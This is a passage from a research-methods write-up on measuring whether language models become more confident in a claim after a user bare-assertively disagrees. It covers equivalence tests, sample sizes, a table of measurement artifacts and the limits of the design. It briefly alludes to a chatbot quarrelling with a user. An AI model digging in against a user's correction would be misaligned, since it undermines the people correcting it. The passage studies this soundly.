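Running each branch more than once reduces the number of claims needed. If half of the variance in *D* comes from noise between runs, four runs per branch instead of one reduce it from 784 to 490. More runs can't reduce it below 392, because the other half of the variance comes from real differences between claims.

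The claims also have to be unrelated. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. For the same reason, twelve scores for one claim count as one observation.

With 784 claims, twelve stated scores and four true/false judgments per claim, the main comparison and its starting scores take about 38,000 requests per model. Adding the same branches with the first answer hidden doubles the number. Jhang's single-author study used about 32,000 requests.

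### Showing that there is no meaningful rise

If the average of *D* isn't significantly different from zero, the challenge may still have had an effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes concluding "no effect" from a nonsignificant result as a common mistake. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example with two groups of 15 people whose average moods differ by 0.32 points (*p* = 0.42). The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

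An **equivalence test** asks whether the data rule out every effect big enough to matter. The team has to choose that size in advance. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, call this the hardest part, and combine the equivalence test with tests for a meaningful rise and a meaningful fall. With a limit of 0.02 and 784 claims, some possible results would be:

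| Average of *D* | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.040 | 0.028 to 0.052 | 0.026 to 0.054 | Meaningful rise |
| +0.015 | 0.003 to 0.027 | 0.001 to 0.029 | Inconclusive |
| +0.005 | −0.007 to 0.017 | −0.009 to 0.019 | Practically zero |
| −0.050 | −0.062 to −0.038 | −0.064 to −0.036 | Meaningful fall |

A change counts as a meaningful rise only if the whole 95% interval is above 0.02, and as "practically zero" only if the whole 90% interval is between −0.02 and 0.02. The estimate in the second row is significantly above zero, so a conventional test would report a rise, but the data don't show whether it is large enough to matter. In Jhang's study, 11 of the 45 tests found an effect in a clear direction, but only one effect was reliably larger than the limit set in advance.

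A team that only wants to rule out a meaningful rise can ignore the lower limit and check that the top of the 90% interval is below 0.02. If the true effect is zero, an experiment with 784 claims has about an 88% chance of passing this test. If the true effect is a rise of 0.01, the chance is only about 40%, so some experiments will be inconclusive.

Jhang used a limit of five points for most probability scores. With that limit, 126 claims would be enough to detect a meaningful difference, but a real rise of four points could count as practically zero.

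### Matching artifacts to branches

| Artifact | Trace in the data | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift over turns | Confidence rises after every message | Re-ask and unrelated text |
| Visible first answer | Confidence is higher wherever the answer is in view, even after a re-ask | Branches with the answer hidden |
| Regression to the mean | Low scores rise and high scores fall in every branch | Re-ask, with fresh starting scores |
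| Ceiling or floor effect | Scores bunch at one end of the scale | Starting scores in every branch |
| Dropped answers | The average rises as the number of scores falls | Any branch, by scoring the original claim every time |
| Confidence in a new answer | Confidence in the final answer rises while confidence in the original claim falls | Disagreement with a wrong answer or good evidence |
| Repeating the claim | Agreement and disagreement raise confidence equally | Agreement |
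| Message length | Evidence and unrelated text have the same effect | Unrelated text |
| Leaning towards "no" | The effect reverses when the question does | Both phrasings in every branch |
| Insensitive measure | No message moves confidence | Disagreement with good evidence |

The last row matters most when the result is "practically zero". If a model's confidence doesn't fall even after good evidence, its failure to rise after a bare objection is only weak evidence against entrenchment. Jhang included a similar check, using advice from someone who had looked into the matter. The advice was expected to shift judgments by at least five points, and it did.

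Entrenchment would produce a pattern that isn't in the table. After bare disagreement, the model's confidence in 1964 would end above both its starting score and the re-ask score, on both measures and in most wordings. Agreement and unrelated text wouldn't raise it as much. If this happened only with the first answer in view, the model would be reacting to a challenge to its own answer, and not just to the words "I don't think it was 1964".

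### Where this design stops working

Choosing claims from the middle of the confidence scale avoids ceiling effects but leaves out the claims a model is surest of. In people, the worldview account predicted backfire for the beliefs they held most firmly. Measuring confidence with token probabilities, converted to log-odds, could extend the test to claims the model is surer of, but the results would be noisier.

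Claims tied to a model's trained values are even harder to test. If a developer has trained a model to hold a position on a moral question, there may be no agreed right answer on which to base the good-evidence message. To find out whether the training causes entrenchment, researchers would need two versions of the model that differ only in that training, and few teams outside the developers could make them.

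This experiment is impractical for long conversations because six possible messages over five turns make 7,776 sequences. The re-ask also stops being neutral, since a user who asks the same question for the fifth time is implying that the first four answers were wrong, and a model could reasonably treat that as a challenge. The messages are also fixed in advance, while real users respond to what the model writes, so studying a quarrel like the one with Bing would need a different experiment.
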